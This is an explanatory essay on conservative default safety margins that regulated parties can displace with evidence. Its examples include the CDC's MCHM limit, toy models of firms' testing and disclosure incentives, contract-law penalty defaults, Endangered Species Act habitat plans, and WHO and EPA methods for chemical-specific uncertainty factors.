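# Conservative default margins that regulated parties can reduce with evidence

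## What a default margin is and when testing against it pays

Regulators often have to set a safe limit for a substance that nobody has studied in people. They usually take the highest dose that did no visible harm to laboratory animals and divide it by a fixed number, most often 100. This is a default margin, a cautious allowance that applies when specific evidence is missing. Better evidence can reduce it. If a manufacturer shows that people break the substance down much as rats do, for example, the regulator may agree to divide by a smaller number. Chemical law, carbon pricing and bank regulation all contain such allowances, and people disagree about whether AI developers should face them too. A default margin is meant to protect the public while the facts are unknown. It is also meant to give whoever would profit from a smaller margin a reason to find out the facts.

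The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had to use this method quickly after a spill in West Virginia. On 9 January 2014, a liquid for washing coal leaked from a storage tank into the Elk River, which supplied drinking water to about 300,000 people around Charleston. The CDC had to say how much of the liquid's main ingredient, 4-methylcyclohexanemethanol (MCHM), people could safely drink, and it had very little evidence. According to Toxicology Excellence for Risk Assessment's *Report of Expert Panel Review of Screening Levels for Exposure to Chemicals* (2014), the CDC relied on a four-week rat experiment that Eastman Kodak had reported in 1990, in which a daily dose of 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight had no effect.

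The CDC divided that dose by 1,000. According to Toxicology Excellence for Risk Assessment (2019), the rats' dose is equivalent to 1,000 milligrams a day for a 10-kilogram child. Dividing by 1,000 gives 1 milligram a day, and if the child drinks one litre of water a day, the limit is 1 milligram per litre, or one part per million. The 1,000 is the product of three factors of ten. The first is there because people may be more sensitive than rats, the second because some people are more sensitive than others, and the third because studies were missing, such as tests on pregnant animals. The environmental group EDF complained that a CDC official kept citing the third factor as accounting for every gap in the data at once.

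Changing the other assumptions behind a limit can matter as much as changing the margin. The expert panel that met that March kept the factor of 1,000 but arrived at a limit of 120 parts per billion, about an eighth of the CDC's. It accounted for the rats having received the chemical only five days a week, for infants on formula (who drink the most for their weight), and for exposure through the skin and lungs.

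The National Toxicology Program, a government programme, later ran the missing tests. Its *NTP Research Program on Chemicals Spilled into the Elk River* (2016) reported that pregnant rats given 200 or 400 milligrams per kilogram a day carried lighter fetuses, but that a person drinking water at the CDC's limit would take in only about 0.1 milligrams per kilogram a day. The programme concluded that the limit had been adequate. The evidence would have been more useful before the tank leaked, when the manufacturer was best placed to supply it.

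### Which margins evidence can move

Displacement means replacing a default, wholly or in part, with evidence about a particular case. Until that happens the default stands, so it settles the burden of proof, the rule for who loses if the evidence is insufficient. Anyone who wanted a looser limit for MCHM had to bring the data. The US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) cancer guidelines assumed, unless someone showed otherwise, that at low doses the risk from a carcinogen falls in proportion to the dose. In 1994 a committee reviewing the EPA's work observed in the National Academies' *Strategies for Improving Risk Assessment* that this assumption puts the burden of persuasion on whoever favours a different model. The committee also listed incentives for research among the aims that should guide the choice of defaults.

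A penalty default is a default rule set to be unwelcome to at least one party, to give that party a reason to reveal information or agree on something else. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner coined the term for contract law. A default margin can work in the same way, even if nobody planned it, provided that the firm dislikes the margin enough and has, or can get, the evidence to displace it. Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp (2013), in *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment*, traced the factor of 100 to two scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), who chose it more or less arbitrarily. An international committee on food additives endorsed it in 1957 for use "in the absence of any evidence to the contrary". The number was therefore provisional from early on, though its users were thinking about safety and hardly at all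 about incentives.

Evidence can change some margins but not others. Wilson (1998), in *Default and Inference Options*, found both kinds in the FDA's rules for food additives. Staff divided the no-effect dose from an animal study by 100, and they could use another procedure if the data justified it. But by statute the agency cannot approve an additive found to cause cancer when people or animals eat it, so a manufacturer gains nothing by presenting excellent evidence that the risk at ordinary doses is close to zero. A fixed rule like this may still be good policy, since it costs little to administer and is hard to lobby against, but it gives manufacturers no reason to research how large the danger is.

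Defaults also differ in whether they are best guesses or deliberately err towards safety. An analyst who has no body weight measurements will use the average and readily adjust it when measurements arrive. Wilson calls this kind of best guess an inference option, and reserves "default option" for a figure that policy may deliberately tilt towards safety and that analysts may abandon only on strong evidence. Wilson gives a bureaucratic explanation for the tilted kind. The FDA had to make more than a hundred decisions on additives each year, senior officials had to leave them to career staff, and a rigid formula limited the political damage a bad decision could do.

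Adam Finkel, a member of the 1994 committee, gave a more principled defence in the National Academies' *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*. Finkel defines a cautious estimate as one that the assessor thinks is more likely to overstate the risk than to understate it. People often choose such estimates when one error is worse than the other. Someone with a plane to catch would rather be ten minutes early than ten minutes late, and so shouldn't plan by a best guess at the travel time. Two colleagues on the committee, Roger McClellan and Warner North, replied in the National Academies' *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment* that a sensible traveller would want a description of the possible delays and how likely each one is, rather than a single number. That is reasonable for a traveller, but a regulator who has to write a limit into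 a permit must pick a number, and whether it is middling or cautious greatly affects whether anybody runs a test.

### A firm decides whether to test

A hypothetical firm sells a product that needs a safety factor. The larger the factor, the less of the product people may use and the less the firm earns. It earns 20 million if the factor is 1, 10 million if it is 4, and 4 million if it is 12. A test costs 1 million. With probability 0.3 it shows that a factor of 1 is enough, and otherwise it shows that the product needs a factor of 12. The firm cares only about expected profit, and the regulator accepts whatever result the firm reports.

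| Default factor | A bad result | Profit without a test (millions) | Expected profit with a test (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | the firm must report it | 10 | 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 4 − 1 = 7.8 |
| 4 | the firm may hide it | 10 | 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 12 |
| 12 | the firm must report it | 4 | 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 4 − 1 = 7.8 |

With a moderate default of 4 and a duty to report, the firm does not test. The regulator therefore learns nothing and applies a factor that is certainly wrong, since the truth is either 1 or 12. Even a free test would not change the firm's decision. Testing would leave it with 8.8 million on average, less than the 10 million it keeps by not testing, because the test would probably show a factor of 12 and the firm would have to report it.

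Without a duty to report, the firm does test, because it can publish a good result and withhold a bad one, which is called selective disclosure. Three times in ten, the regulator ends up with the correct factor of 1. The other seven times, the firm knows that its product needs a factor of 12 but keeps selling it under a factor of 4. The public is no worse protected than if the firm had never tested, but the published results are all favorable.

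Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, analyzed this problem in general form. In their model, the pressure comes from customers, who buy less of a product they think is harmful, and some firms can test more cheaply than others. Firms that must disclose everything test less than firms that may stay silent. Either rule can be better for society, because the extra testing under voluntary disclosure produces good news that would otherwise go undiscovered, and this may outweigh the bad news that firms hide. If firms must pay for all the harm they cause, customers stop caring about the risk and the two rules have the same effect. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition for when voluntary disclosure is better. They did show that firms required to disclose will usually test too little, because each firm pays for the whole test but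 gets only part of the benefit (exactly half if demand is linear).

The theory shows that a duty to report results reduces testing, but it does not show that avoiding this loss generally justifies letting firms withhold results. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) had already examined sellers who can investigate what they are selling. It concluded that sellers gather too much information when they are free to keep silent, and that they should be required to disclose what they find.

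A stricter default is another way to avoid this problem. Under a default of 12, the firm earns only 4 million without testing, and a bad result would cost it only the price of the test. It therefore tests, and has no motive to hide the result. Any default that leaves the firm with less than 7.8 million is enough to make it test. If profit falls evenly between a factor of 4 and a factor of 12, that means a default of about 7. But at 7 the firm would still want to hide a bad result, so the regulator would still need the duty to report and a way to enforce it.

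A duty to disclose test results is hard to enforce because the regulator has to know that a test took place. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can find out at least some of the time, because it can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath, which a private auditor cannot do. Suppose that the regulator in the example, with its default of 4, discovers a buried result with probability q and then imposes the factor of 12 with no further penalty. Testing is then worth 12 − 4.2q million to the firm, which is more than 10 million as long as q is below about 0.48. In this example, the firm tests and conceals unfavorable results if the regulator would discover fewer than about half of them, and otherwise it doesn't test. Registers of studies make concealment harder. In the European Union, authorities checking a new pesticide application also check the company's notification of its studies,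 according to *Approval process*, a guide from Ctgb, the Dutch pesticide authority.

The regulator could also order the test. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of US rules that require bicycle makers to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one. Ordering a test works when the regulator knows which test is worth running. Often only the firm knows what a test would cost or what it is likely to show, and a default has the advantage of leaving the decision to the firm.

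A regulator that sets a default of 12 treats silence as bad news. When disclosure is voluntary, customers in Polinsky and Shavell's model also suspect that a silent firm is hiding something and value its product less, but they stop short of assuming the worst because some silent firms have not tested. A regulator with a strict default does assume the worst, which is hard on a firm that doesn't know its product's risk and cannot afford to test.

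Real defaults may be less strict than they look. Martin and colleagues argue that toxicologists meant the factor of 100 as an adequate allowance, not a worst case. If so, it is closer to the 4 in the example than to the 12, and a manufacturer that studies its chemical closely risks finding that the chemical needs a larger factor. Martin and colleagues also want precautionary rules to reward better data, but by the arithmetic above, a merely adequate default rewards testing only for firms that already have good reason to expect favorable results.

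### Leaving the market

So far the firm has stayed in business whatever happens. Suppose instead that it has an extra 9 million of fixed costs, so that it earns 11 million under a factor of 1 and 1 million under a factor of 4, but loses 5 million under a factor of 12. Suppose also that the chance of a good test result is only 0.05. Under the default of 12, the firm would lose money by selling without a test. Testing first and leaving if the result is bad has an expected value of 0.05 × 11 − 1, a loss of 0.45 million. Leaving at once costs nothing, so the firm does that, and the default removes a product without producing any data. Under a default of 4, the firm would also have skipped the test, but it would have stayed and made 1 million.

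By the firm's own odds, that does not matter very much, because there was a 19 in 20 chance that the product needed a factor at which it would be unprofitable. A product that is quite likely to be harmless but sells little is a more troubling case. If it would earn only 2 million under a factor of 1, its maker will leave the market without testing even with a 0.4 chance of a good result, because 0.4 × 2 million is less than the 1 million that the test costs. A testing subsidy would help here, although it did not help the comfortable firm facing a default of 4. Half a million towards the test would be enough to make either this maker or the firm with a 1 in 20 chance run it.

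The EU's review of older pesticides suggests how often companies may give up a substance rather than defend it with evidence. To keep selling a substance that was on the market before 1993, companies had to submit a dossier of studies, so in effect the default was no sales at all. The review took 16 years and covered more than 1,000 substances. Pest Magazine's *Pesticide review programme completed under Directive 91/414/EEC* (2015) reports that regulators approved 26% and failed 7%. The other 67%, more than nine times as many as failed, dropped out because companies sent no dossier, sent an incomplete one or withdrew it. The website Bakenet reports about 70 failures, for which the evaluation did not show safe use. The figures don't include companies' reasons for dropping out. The rule looks good if they feared what the studies would reveal, but wasteful if they simply sold too little to pay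 for the studies, and both may have happened.

Substances still leave the market this way. Companies must apply for renewal at least 36 months before an approval expires (Fructidor, *EU pesticide review update signals changes for fresh produce suppliers*). A December 2024 list from the grain trade association Gafta (2024) included metaflumizone, gamma-cyhalothrin and three other active ingredients whose makers had not applied or had withdrawn their applications.

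### The general condition

All these cases fit one inequality. Let d be the default factor, g the factor after a good result and b the factor after a bad one, with d larger than g and no larger than b. Let p be the probability of a good result and c the cost of the test. Write V(f) for the firm's profit under a factor f, counted as zero if the firm would do better to leave. A firm with a duty to report will test if

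p × (V(g) − V(d)) − (1 − p) × (V(d) − V(b)) > c

The first product is what the firm can expect to gain from good news, and the second is what it can expect to lose from bad news. A firm that may hide bad news never suffers that loss, so it will test if

p × (V(g) − V(d)) > c

When the regulator sets d equal to b, the loss is zero and the two conditions are the same, so the duty to report did not discourage testing under the default of 12. When V(d) is zero and the condition fails, the firm leaves without testing. Whether the firm tests therefore depends on the strictness of the default, the cost of testing, the odds of a good result, the duty to report and the option to leave.

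A strict default encourages a firm to test only to the extent that replacing the default would change what the firm earns. Replacing it might change nothing under the US Clean Air Act, which listed 189 hazardous air pollutants. Most sources emit more than one, and the equipment that controls one usually controls the others, so a company that proved one pollutant harmless would still need the equipment. The National Academies committee therefore doubted that industry would have much incentive to petition for removals from the list.

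The odds, p, are the chance that the facts are favourable and that the regulator accepts the proof. Finkel disagreed with McClellan and North mainly about when the regulator should accept it. Finkel thought that a cautious default suited the way research is funded, because far more money goes to theories that would lower risk estimates than to theories that would raise them. But Finkel would have let the EPA drop a default only when knowledgeable scientists generally agreed that the replacement was itself at the cautious end of what is plausible. McClellan and North did not object to cautious defaults, but they thought this test was so demanding that it would discourage the research. They gave formaldehyde as an example of what might be lost. The upper estimate of its cancer risk at one part per million was 0.016 on the default assumptions. The estimate fell to 0.0028 when analysts used measurements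 from rats of how much of the chemical reaches the tissue where cancers might start, and then to 0.00033 when they used measurements from monkeys.

In the inequality, a cautious default encourages testing by raising V(g) − V(d), while a demanding standard of proof discourages it by lowering p. If a regulator adopts both, the net effect depends on the stakes. For the invented firm with no fixed costs, a default of 12 and a 0.3 chance of favourable facts, a test costs 1 million and a good result is worth 16 million more than the default. The regulator would have to reject nearly four in five good results before that firm gave up testing. If a good result were worth only 4 million more than the default, rejecting one in five would be enough.

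## Penalty defaults in contract law and their move into regulation

Law teachers usually explain penalty defaults with an English case about a flour mill. In May 1853 the crankshaft of the steam engine at the Hadleys' mill in Gloucester broke, and they had no spare. They hired the carrier Pickford & Co., in which Baxendale was a partner, to take the broken shaft to engineers in Greenwich, who needed it as the pattern for a new one. Pickford delivered it several days late. The mill stood idle in the meantime, and the Hadleys sued for their lost profits.

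A jury sided with the Hadleys, but in *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854) the Court of Exchequer ordered a new trial. The judges held that someone who breaks a contract must pay for the losses that ordinarily follow from such a breach, but must pay for unusual losses only if both sides could have foreseen them when they made the contract. They reasoned that a late shaft doesn't ordinarily stop a mill, because a miller may well own a spare. The Hadleys could therefore recover their lost profits only if the carrier had known that the mill couldn't run without the shaft. According to the published report of the case, the Hadleys' servant told Pickford's clerk that the mill had stopped, but the judges reasoned as if he had mentioned only a broken mill shaft.

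### What silence costs the miller

Ayres and Gertner, in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), read the rule as a penalty on customers who keep quiet. According to Karkkainen's summary of their argument in *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation* (2006), a customer with unusually large potential losses would like the carrier to be liable for all of them, and under such a rule could shift the risk to an unsuspecting carrier by saying nothing.

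In an invented example, 90 of every 100 customers lose £10 if their parcel is late, and the other 10 are millers, who lose £200. With standard handling, one parcel in ten is late. Careful handling cuts that to one in fifty but costs the carrier £5 more, which is worth paying for a miller's parcel but not for an ordinary one. Carriers compete, so they charge what a parcel costs them, but they can't tell who is a miller. Arranging special terms takes £2 worth of a customer's time. The table gives each customer's expected cost on top of the basic fare, including any loss the carrier doesn't compensate.

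| Default rule | Customer | Says nothing | Arranges special terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier pays for all losses | Miller | £2.90 | £11 |
| Carrier pays for all losses | Ordinary | £2.90 | £3 |
| Carrier pays for ordinary losses only | Miller | £20 | £11 |
| Carrier pays for ordinary losses only | Ordinary | £1 | no reason to |

If carriers must pay for all losses, no customer tells them how much a delay would cost. The millers get £20 worth of cover for £2.90, at the ordinary customers' expense, and carriers take no special care with the millers' shafts. The 100 customers together bear £290 in expected costs. Under the *Hadley* rule, the millers disclose their potential losses, carriers handle their shafts carefully, and the total falls to £200.

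Ayres and Gertner concluded that when one party profits by hiding important information, filling a gap in a contract with an unwelcome term can work better than using the term the parties would have agreed on. Courts and scholars had commonly assumed that judges should use the latter. A miller and a carrier who both knew the stakes would have agreed on careful handling and full cover for £9. But if judges awarded full cover even to millers who hadn't disclosed the stakes, millers would go on withholding that information.

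They made a similar argument about parties who leave a gap because a court will fill it later at public expense. American sales law supplies a reasonable price if a contract has none, but courts generally won't supply a missing quantity. This in effect sets the quantity at zero, which hardly any parties would choose. The rule still makes sense because the parties can easily write down a number, whereas a court might need days of testimony to work out what it should have been.

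The *Hadley* rule can cost more than full liability. If 90 of the 100 customers were millers, 90 people would have to arrange special terms under the *Hadley* rule, and the total cost would be £1,000. Under full liability, carriers would treat every silent customer as a miller, the ten ordinary customers would speak up to get a lower price, and the total cost would be £840. A good default therefore depends on how many people would have to negotiate different terms and how much that would cost them. A looser limit on damages may also be better than the strictest one. In *Quantifying Foreseeability* (2006), Oren Bar-Gill calculated that when communication costs are low, the best cap is well above the average customer's loss.

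Disclosing a potential loss can also hurt the customer. A carrier with no competitors might raise its price on learning that the mill is idle, and a miller who expected a surcharge of more than £9 would rather stay silent and take the risk. Adler (1999), in *The Questionable Ascent of Hadley v. Baxendale*, objected that the theory treats the loss from a broken contract as certain. When losses depend on chance, a customer who knows that a large one is likely may prefer to stay silent and be treated like other customers, even under a penalty default. Ayres and Gertner accepted that this could happen but thought it neither inevitable nor necessarily common, and Adler, in *Hadley reprise*, emphatically agreed.

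### Whether contract law contains any penalty defaults

Posner (2006), in *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law*, made a more sweeping objection, calling the penalty default "a theoretical curiosity that has no existence in contract doctrine". Posner argued that the supposed examples have other explanations, and the carrier example shows why that is plausible. Ninety of the 100 customers are better off under the *Hadley* rule than under full liability, so a judge could have arrived at the rule by asking what most customers want, without any thought of drawing out information. The missing quantity example also has another explanation, since two people who haven't settled how much they are trading may not have made a deal yet.

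Ayres (2006), in *Ya-Huh*, replied that penalty defaults exist and that they should. With the second claim, he was answering the economist Eric Maskin, who had set aside what the law does and asked, in *On the Rationale for Penalty Default Rules*, whether theory gives any reason to want such rules. Ayres read Maskin as concluding that they are inefficient.

Much of the disagreement with Posner is about how to define a penalty default, and Ayres and Gertner's article supports both sides. They wrote that penalty defaults are set at what "the parties would not want", which suggests a term that is generally unpopular. They also wrote that such a default gives "at least one party" a reason to contract around it. In the carrier example, the *Hadley* rule fits only the second description, because the millers dislike it enough to speak up. The second description is the one that matters for designing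 a default to obtain information. But Posner's objection still has some force, because if judges were only giving most people what they wanted, contract law offers little experience of setting harsh terms on purpose.

The best candidate for a penalty default may be *contra proferentem*, the rule that courts read an ambiguous contract term against whoever drafted it. Posner thought it was not a penalty default. Boardman (2013), in *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law*, argues that it is, at least for insurance, where many judges apply it to punish insurers for vague clauses and make them write better ones. Boardman also thinks the rule works badly, because policyholders are hard to inform however clear the clause, and because an insurer can be indifferent to a penalty that falls equally on its competitors if customers end up paying for it.

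That second weakness also matters outside insurance. If every maker of a chemical faces the same default and passes the cost on to customers, displacing it may add little to any one firm's profit. A firm gains more if it can displace the default for its own product alone, because it can then undercut the others. It has much less reason to pay for tests whose results would help all its competitors as much as itself.

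Some contract scholars doubt efforts to design better defaults. In the same 2006 symposium as Maskin, Curtis Bridgeman reported Alan Schwartz and Robert Scott's view that contract law has very few true default rules, and that courts and drafting bodies are poorly equipped to write a set that would suit everybody. Schwartz and Scott (2016) argued that the people who draft such rules lack the information to make them efficient. A penalty default partly answers this objection, because the drafter does not have to know which customers are millers. But the drafter does need some idea of how many there are and how burdensome it is for them to disclose their situation.

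### When the other side is a regulator

Regulators also lack information, which is one reason the idea appealed to environmental lawyers. In 1992, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite suggested using penalty defaults in regulation but did not take the suggestion far. Karkkainen developed it into a theory, in which a regulatory penalty default is a harsh requirement that a company or landowner can escape by proposing an alternative that the regulator approves. Karkkainen's model case is California's Proposition 65, which makes businesses warn people about certain toxic exposures unless they can show that the risk is insignificant.

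Karkkainen argues that a regulatory default can make people produce information as well as disclose it, which is especially useful when the party that lacks the facts is also the one best placed to find them. The miller in Hadley v. Baxendale already knew that the mill had stopped and only had to tell the carrier, which would have taken a few minutes. A landowner may not know how many rare butterflies live on a hillside, and perhaps nobody else does either. Deciding whether to find out is harder than deciding whether to disclose, because a survey or an experiment can be expensive and may turn up something unwelcome.

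The regulator also has to agree, and its motives differ from a carrier's. A carrier who hears about an idle mill can earn money by offering better service. An official who grants an exemption usually earns nothing and may get the blame if it goes wrong. If one carrier refuses, the miller can try another, but a landowner cannot take an application to a rival wildlife agency.

A miller has little reason to exaggerate his potential losses, since he would pay the carrier for extra care he doesn't need. A company that wants an exemption benefits from making its case look as good as possible, so the regulator has to check its claims. The miller and carrier also bear most of the consequences of their bargain, whereas a developer and an official may agree on terms that suit them both but harm a species or the neighbours. Ideally, Karkkainen would therefore have the regulator approve an alternative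 only if it protects the environment at least as well as the default.

In *Regulating Opt Out*, Ayres (2012) calls the conditions for displacing a default "altering rules" and argues that lawmakers should weigh the burden of meeting them against the harm from mistakes. A clearly worded clause is often enough to displace a default in a contract, but a regulation may require years of fieldwork followed by an official's judgment. People will put up with the default or ignore it if the altering rule is too demanding, and will escape it with little evidence if the rule is too lax.

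Some defaults lead people to produce less information. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to write a long environmental impact statement before they do anything that would significantly affect the environment. Karkkainen treats this requirement as an accidental penalty default, which agencies want to avoid. They do so by adding protective measures to a project until they can find, after a much shorter assessment, that it will have no significant impact. Agencies make about 50,000 such findings a year, and Karkkainen thinks a large fraction of them probably depend on added measures.

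Karkkainen gives this practice some credit for reducing environmental harm. Critics call it an evasion, because the agency chooses its measures without the study that might have shown which ones were needed. Both may be right. Agencies want to avoid the research itself, so the default pushes them to make projects cleaner instead of studying their effects. A default margin on a chemical encourages research, because the manufacturer wants to escape the limit on sales and needs evidence to do so.

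### Butterflies, a songbird and the Endangered Species Act

Karkkainen's fullest example began as an ordinary prohibition. Section 9 of the US Endangered Species Act of 1973 forbids anyone to "take" an animal of a listed endangered species. Under the regulations, taking includes changing the species' habitat so much that animals die or are injured because they can no longer breed, feed or shelter properly. The owner of a forest or a building plot could therefore lose most of the land's value if a listed species, such as a butterfly, lived there.

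Developers ran into this when they wanted to build houses on San Bruno Mountain, just south of San Francisco. After a two-year biological study concluded that the butterflies would lose their habitat even if nobody built anything, the developers offered to build on less of the land and make most of the rest a reserve, where they would clear invasive plants, replant the native species that the butterflies needed and pay for continuing management. The US Fish and Wildlife Service found the offer persuasive but had no legal power to accept it. In 1982 Congress enacted a new section 10(a), which let the service permit some incidental harm to a listed species if the applicant produced a satisfactory habitat conservation plan and the harm would not appreciably reduce the species' chances of survival and recovery.

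Congress expected more bargains like this one, but for many years landowners rarely applied. Karkkainen gives several reasons. A plan was expensive, and the statute left the service so much discretion that an applicant could not count on getting a permit. Enforcement was also patchy, so an owner who went ahead without a permit would probably not be penalized.

These reasons reinforce one another. Suppose a landowner can make $10 million by building on habitat, and a plan costs $2 million whether or not the service approves it. A refusal ends the project, because the service now knows about it. If the service approves half of all applications, applying is worth 0.5 × $10 million − $2 million, or $3 million. A landowner who builds without applying loses the $10 million if caught, but still does better on average than by applying unless the service catches at least 70% of offenders. If the service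 approves 90% of applications, applying is worth $7 million, and catching 30% is enough. A regulator can make up for fairly weak enforcement by being predictable about approvals, but if it is both lax and unpredictable, it will receive few applications and little information.

The position changed in the 1990s under Bruce Babbitt, President Clinton's Secretary of the Interior. The California gnatcatcher, a small and unremarkable songbird, lived in coastal scrub that was disappearing under new suburbs. Listing it under the Act threatened development across large parts of San Diego, Orange and Riverside counties. Babbitt expected that the listing would force southern California to look for alternatives to sprawl, and it did. Landowners and developers sat down with conservationists and with local, state and federal officials. They drew up regional plans that set aside thousands of acres as core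 reserves and restricted building around the edges. (The Orange and San Diego plans technically relied on another section of the Act, which had the same effect.)

By September 2001 there were more than 360 habitat conservation plans, covering 30 million acres. To get approval, applicants had to describe the land and its vegetation, supply counts of the species, and identify what those species needed and what threatened them. Karkkainen doubts that officials writing rules from above could have matched the local detail of the resulting measures.

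The prohibition dated from 1973 and the exemption from 1982, so a harsh default with an exemption was not enough by itself. The difference came when landowners started to believe in both the threat and the exemption. Babbitt made the threat credible and promoted the plans at the same time, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. The number of plans reflects bargaining and doesn't show that the surveys were accurate or that the animals did better. An earlier article, *Adaptive Ecosystem Management and Regulatory Penalty Defaults* (Karkkainen, 2003), called the plans an imperfect example and warned that agencies might exploit their position and that bargaining might fail.

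To some landowners in southern California, the supposedly voluntary negotiations looked a lot like extortion, and Karkkainen concedes that the line between a principled penalty default and extortion is a fine one. The government had decided to list the gnatcatcher, could choose whether to enforce the prohibition, and set the conditions for an exemption. Under the statute, an applicant had to meet the stated requirements and any "other measures that the Secretary may require". A demand that a developer restore gnatcatcher habitat is easy to defend, because the prohibition exists to protect the bird. If an official used the same threat to get a new road or a sports field, it would be fair to call that extortion.

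Clear conditions for approval make this kind of abuse harder. They also encourage applications, since landowners can judge their chances before they pay for a survey. But an agency that knows little about a place may not be able to write good conditions in advance. Karkkainen recommends that agencies keep raising both the default and the standard for escaping it as they learn more. This keeps old agreements from becoming out of date, but it may also discourage later applicants. Landowners who expect the agency to use this year's survey to justify tougher demands next year have a reason to survey as little as possible.

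## Toxicology's tenfold factors and the chemical data that replace them

Chemical manufacturers have clearer instructions than the landowners who applied for wildlife permits, who could not be sure which surveys would satisfy the agency. The World Health Organization's *Chemical-Specific Adjustment Factors for Interspecies Differences and Human Variability* (2005), a manual for people who set exposure limits, explains how to replace the factor of 100 piece by piece, including what to measure, in how many people, and how to turn the measurements into a new factor. Toxicology is therefore a good place to check whether companies produce evidence when they know in advance what would count.

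### How the factor of 100 breaks down

The manual's factor of 100 combines two of the three tenfold factors that the CDC used for MCHM, one for differences between animals and people and one for differences among people. It omits the third, which covers missing studies. Toxicologists call such numbers uncertainty factors because they allow for what a study does not show.

A chemical might harm people more than rats because people excrete it more slowly, so that the same dose leaves more of it in their blood. This is a difference in toxicokinetics, which is what the body does to a substance: how it absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes it. Or the same concentration might do more damage in human tissue than in rat tissue. This is a difference in toxicodynamics, which is what the substance does to the body once it reaches the target tissue. Laboratories usually study the two separately,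 so one study can rarely justify replacing a whole factor of ten. WHO therefore gives each of them its own share:

| | Kinetics | Dynamics | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| From animals to average people | 4.0 | 2.5 | 10 |
| From average to sensitive people | 3.16 | 3.16 | 10 |

The 4.0 is based on differences in blood flow. For their size, rats pump blood through the heart, liver and kidneys about four times as fast as people do, so they generally clear chemicals faster. Dividing the tenfold factor by 4.0 leaves 2.5. The toxicologist Andrew Renwick proposed this scheme in 1993 and suggested the same split for differences among people. A year later, a WHO group decided that the data on people were too limited to justify an uneven split. Renwick and a colleague later found support for an even split in kinetic data on 60 chemicals and measurements of 49 effects.

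Martin and colleagues are less impressed by these numbers. Renwick began with a few drugs and artificial sweeteners, and conceded that the data would have supported a factor of ten just for kinetic differences between species, but wanted the parts to multiply to 100 so that adopting the scheme "would not require a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants". Regulators could then accept new data on one chemical at a time without reopening every existing limit.

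### Deriving a chemical-specific factor

A chemical-specific adjustment factor (CSAF) is calculated from data on one chemical and replaces part of a default uncertainty factor. To derive one, an assessor first identifies whether the chemical itself or something the body turns it into causes the harm. One method is to block the enzyme that breaks the chemical down in test animals. If the animals then suffer less harm, a breakdown product is probably responsible, and if they suffer more, it is probably the original chemical. If nobody can identify the harmful substance, the default stays, except that WHO says assessors should consider using a higher factor if the data support one.

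For kinetics, the assessor next chooses a measure of the body's exposure to the active substance. This may be the peak concentration in the blood or the area under the curve, which adds up the concentration over time. The peak can matter more for carbamate pesticides, which quickly block an enzyme that nerves need. Harm from months or years of exposure normally depends on the area. When the evidence doesn't show which measure to use, WHO recommends the area, because it tends to differ more between species and the result is likely to be more protective.

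The assessor must also judge whether the data are good enough. The volunteers should resemble the people at risk and take the chemical by the same route as the public and in similar amounts. The animals should get roughly the dose from which the assessor will calculate the limit. Human studies can be ethical because the doses can be far too low to do harm. The studies can also be small. To compare species, WHO asks for a standard error below about 20% of the average, which normally takes about five people.

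The factor for kinetic differences between species is then the average internal exposure in humans divided by the average in animals for the same dose per kilogram. If people's internal exposure is twice that of rats, the factor is 2 instead of 4.0, and the total falls from 100 to 50. For dynamics, the assessor usually compares tissues in the laboratory and replaces the 2.5 with the concentration that produces an effect of a given size in animal tissue divided by the concentration that produces it in human tissue.

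Differences among people are harder to handle because an average is not enough. The assessor needs to know how internal exposure varies across the population and then has to choose which percentile to use. If exposure follows a lognormal distribution, a common skewed curve, with a geometric standard deviation of 1.5, someone at the 95th percentile has 1.9 times the typical exposure and someone at the 99th has 2.6 times. Either number could replace the default of 3.16. WHO treats the choice of percentile as a policy decision, which may depend on how severe the harm is and how solid the data are, so a company may not know what factor it will get even after its study is finished. If there is a distinct sensitive group, such as people who inherit a slow version of an enzyme, the official who sets the limit should see separate figures for that group.

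Careless work can also leave the company with a higher factor. Errors in a comparison of species may push the factor up or down, but random errors in a study of human variation make people look more different from one another than they are, which raises the factor.

Finally, the assessor multiplies the new factors by whichever defaults remain:

composite factor = animal-to-human kinetics × animal-to-human dynamics × human kinetics × human dynamics

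If the result is below 100, the assessor has to check whether a different kind of harm now determines the limit. Suppose the highest harmless dose of a chemical is 10 milligrams per kilogram a day for the kidneys and 20 for the liver. Dividing both by 100 gives 0.1 and 0.2, so the limit is the lower figure, 0.1. A study of kidney tissue then reduces the factor for kidney damage to 25, which raises the kidney figure to 0.4. But the factor for liver damage is still 100, so the limit only doubles to 0.2, even though the company's kidney evidence supports a fourfold increase.

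### Boron, step by step

Boron occurs naturally in fruit and vegetables, and industry uses it in borax and boric acid. EPA's *Boron and Compounds*, a summary first posted in 1989 and revised in 2004, shows how the agency replaced half of the default subfactors for boron. The revised assessment starts from experiments in which pregnant rats that ate boric acid carried lighter fetuses. EPA chose a starting dose of 10.3 milligrams of boron per kilogram of body weight a day, a statistical lower bound on the dose that reduces average fetal weight by 5%.

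The kinetics of boron are unusually simple. The body doesn't break it down and gets rid of almost all of it in urine, so the amount in the blood depends mainly on how fast the kidneys remove it. Researchers measure this as clearance, the volume of blood plasma that the kidneys clear of boron each minute. Pregnant rats averaged 1.00 millilitre a minute and weighed 0.303 kilograms, while pregnant women averaged 66.1 millilitres and weighed 67.6 kilograms. Kilogram for kilogram, then, the rats cleared boron about 3.4 times as fast. Rats also absorb slightly more of the boron they eat, 95% against 92%, which brings the ratio down a little:

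(1.00 / 66.1) × (67.6 / 0.303) × (0.92 / 0.95) = 3.3

EPA suspected that the women's true clearance was higher, perhaps 86 to 107 millilitres a minute. That would have reduced the factor to between 2.0 and 2.5, but it did not think the evidence was strong enough to use.

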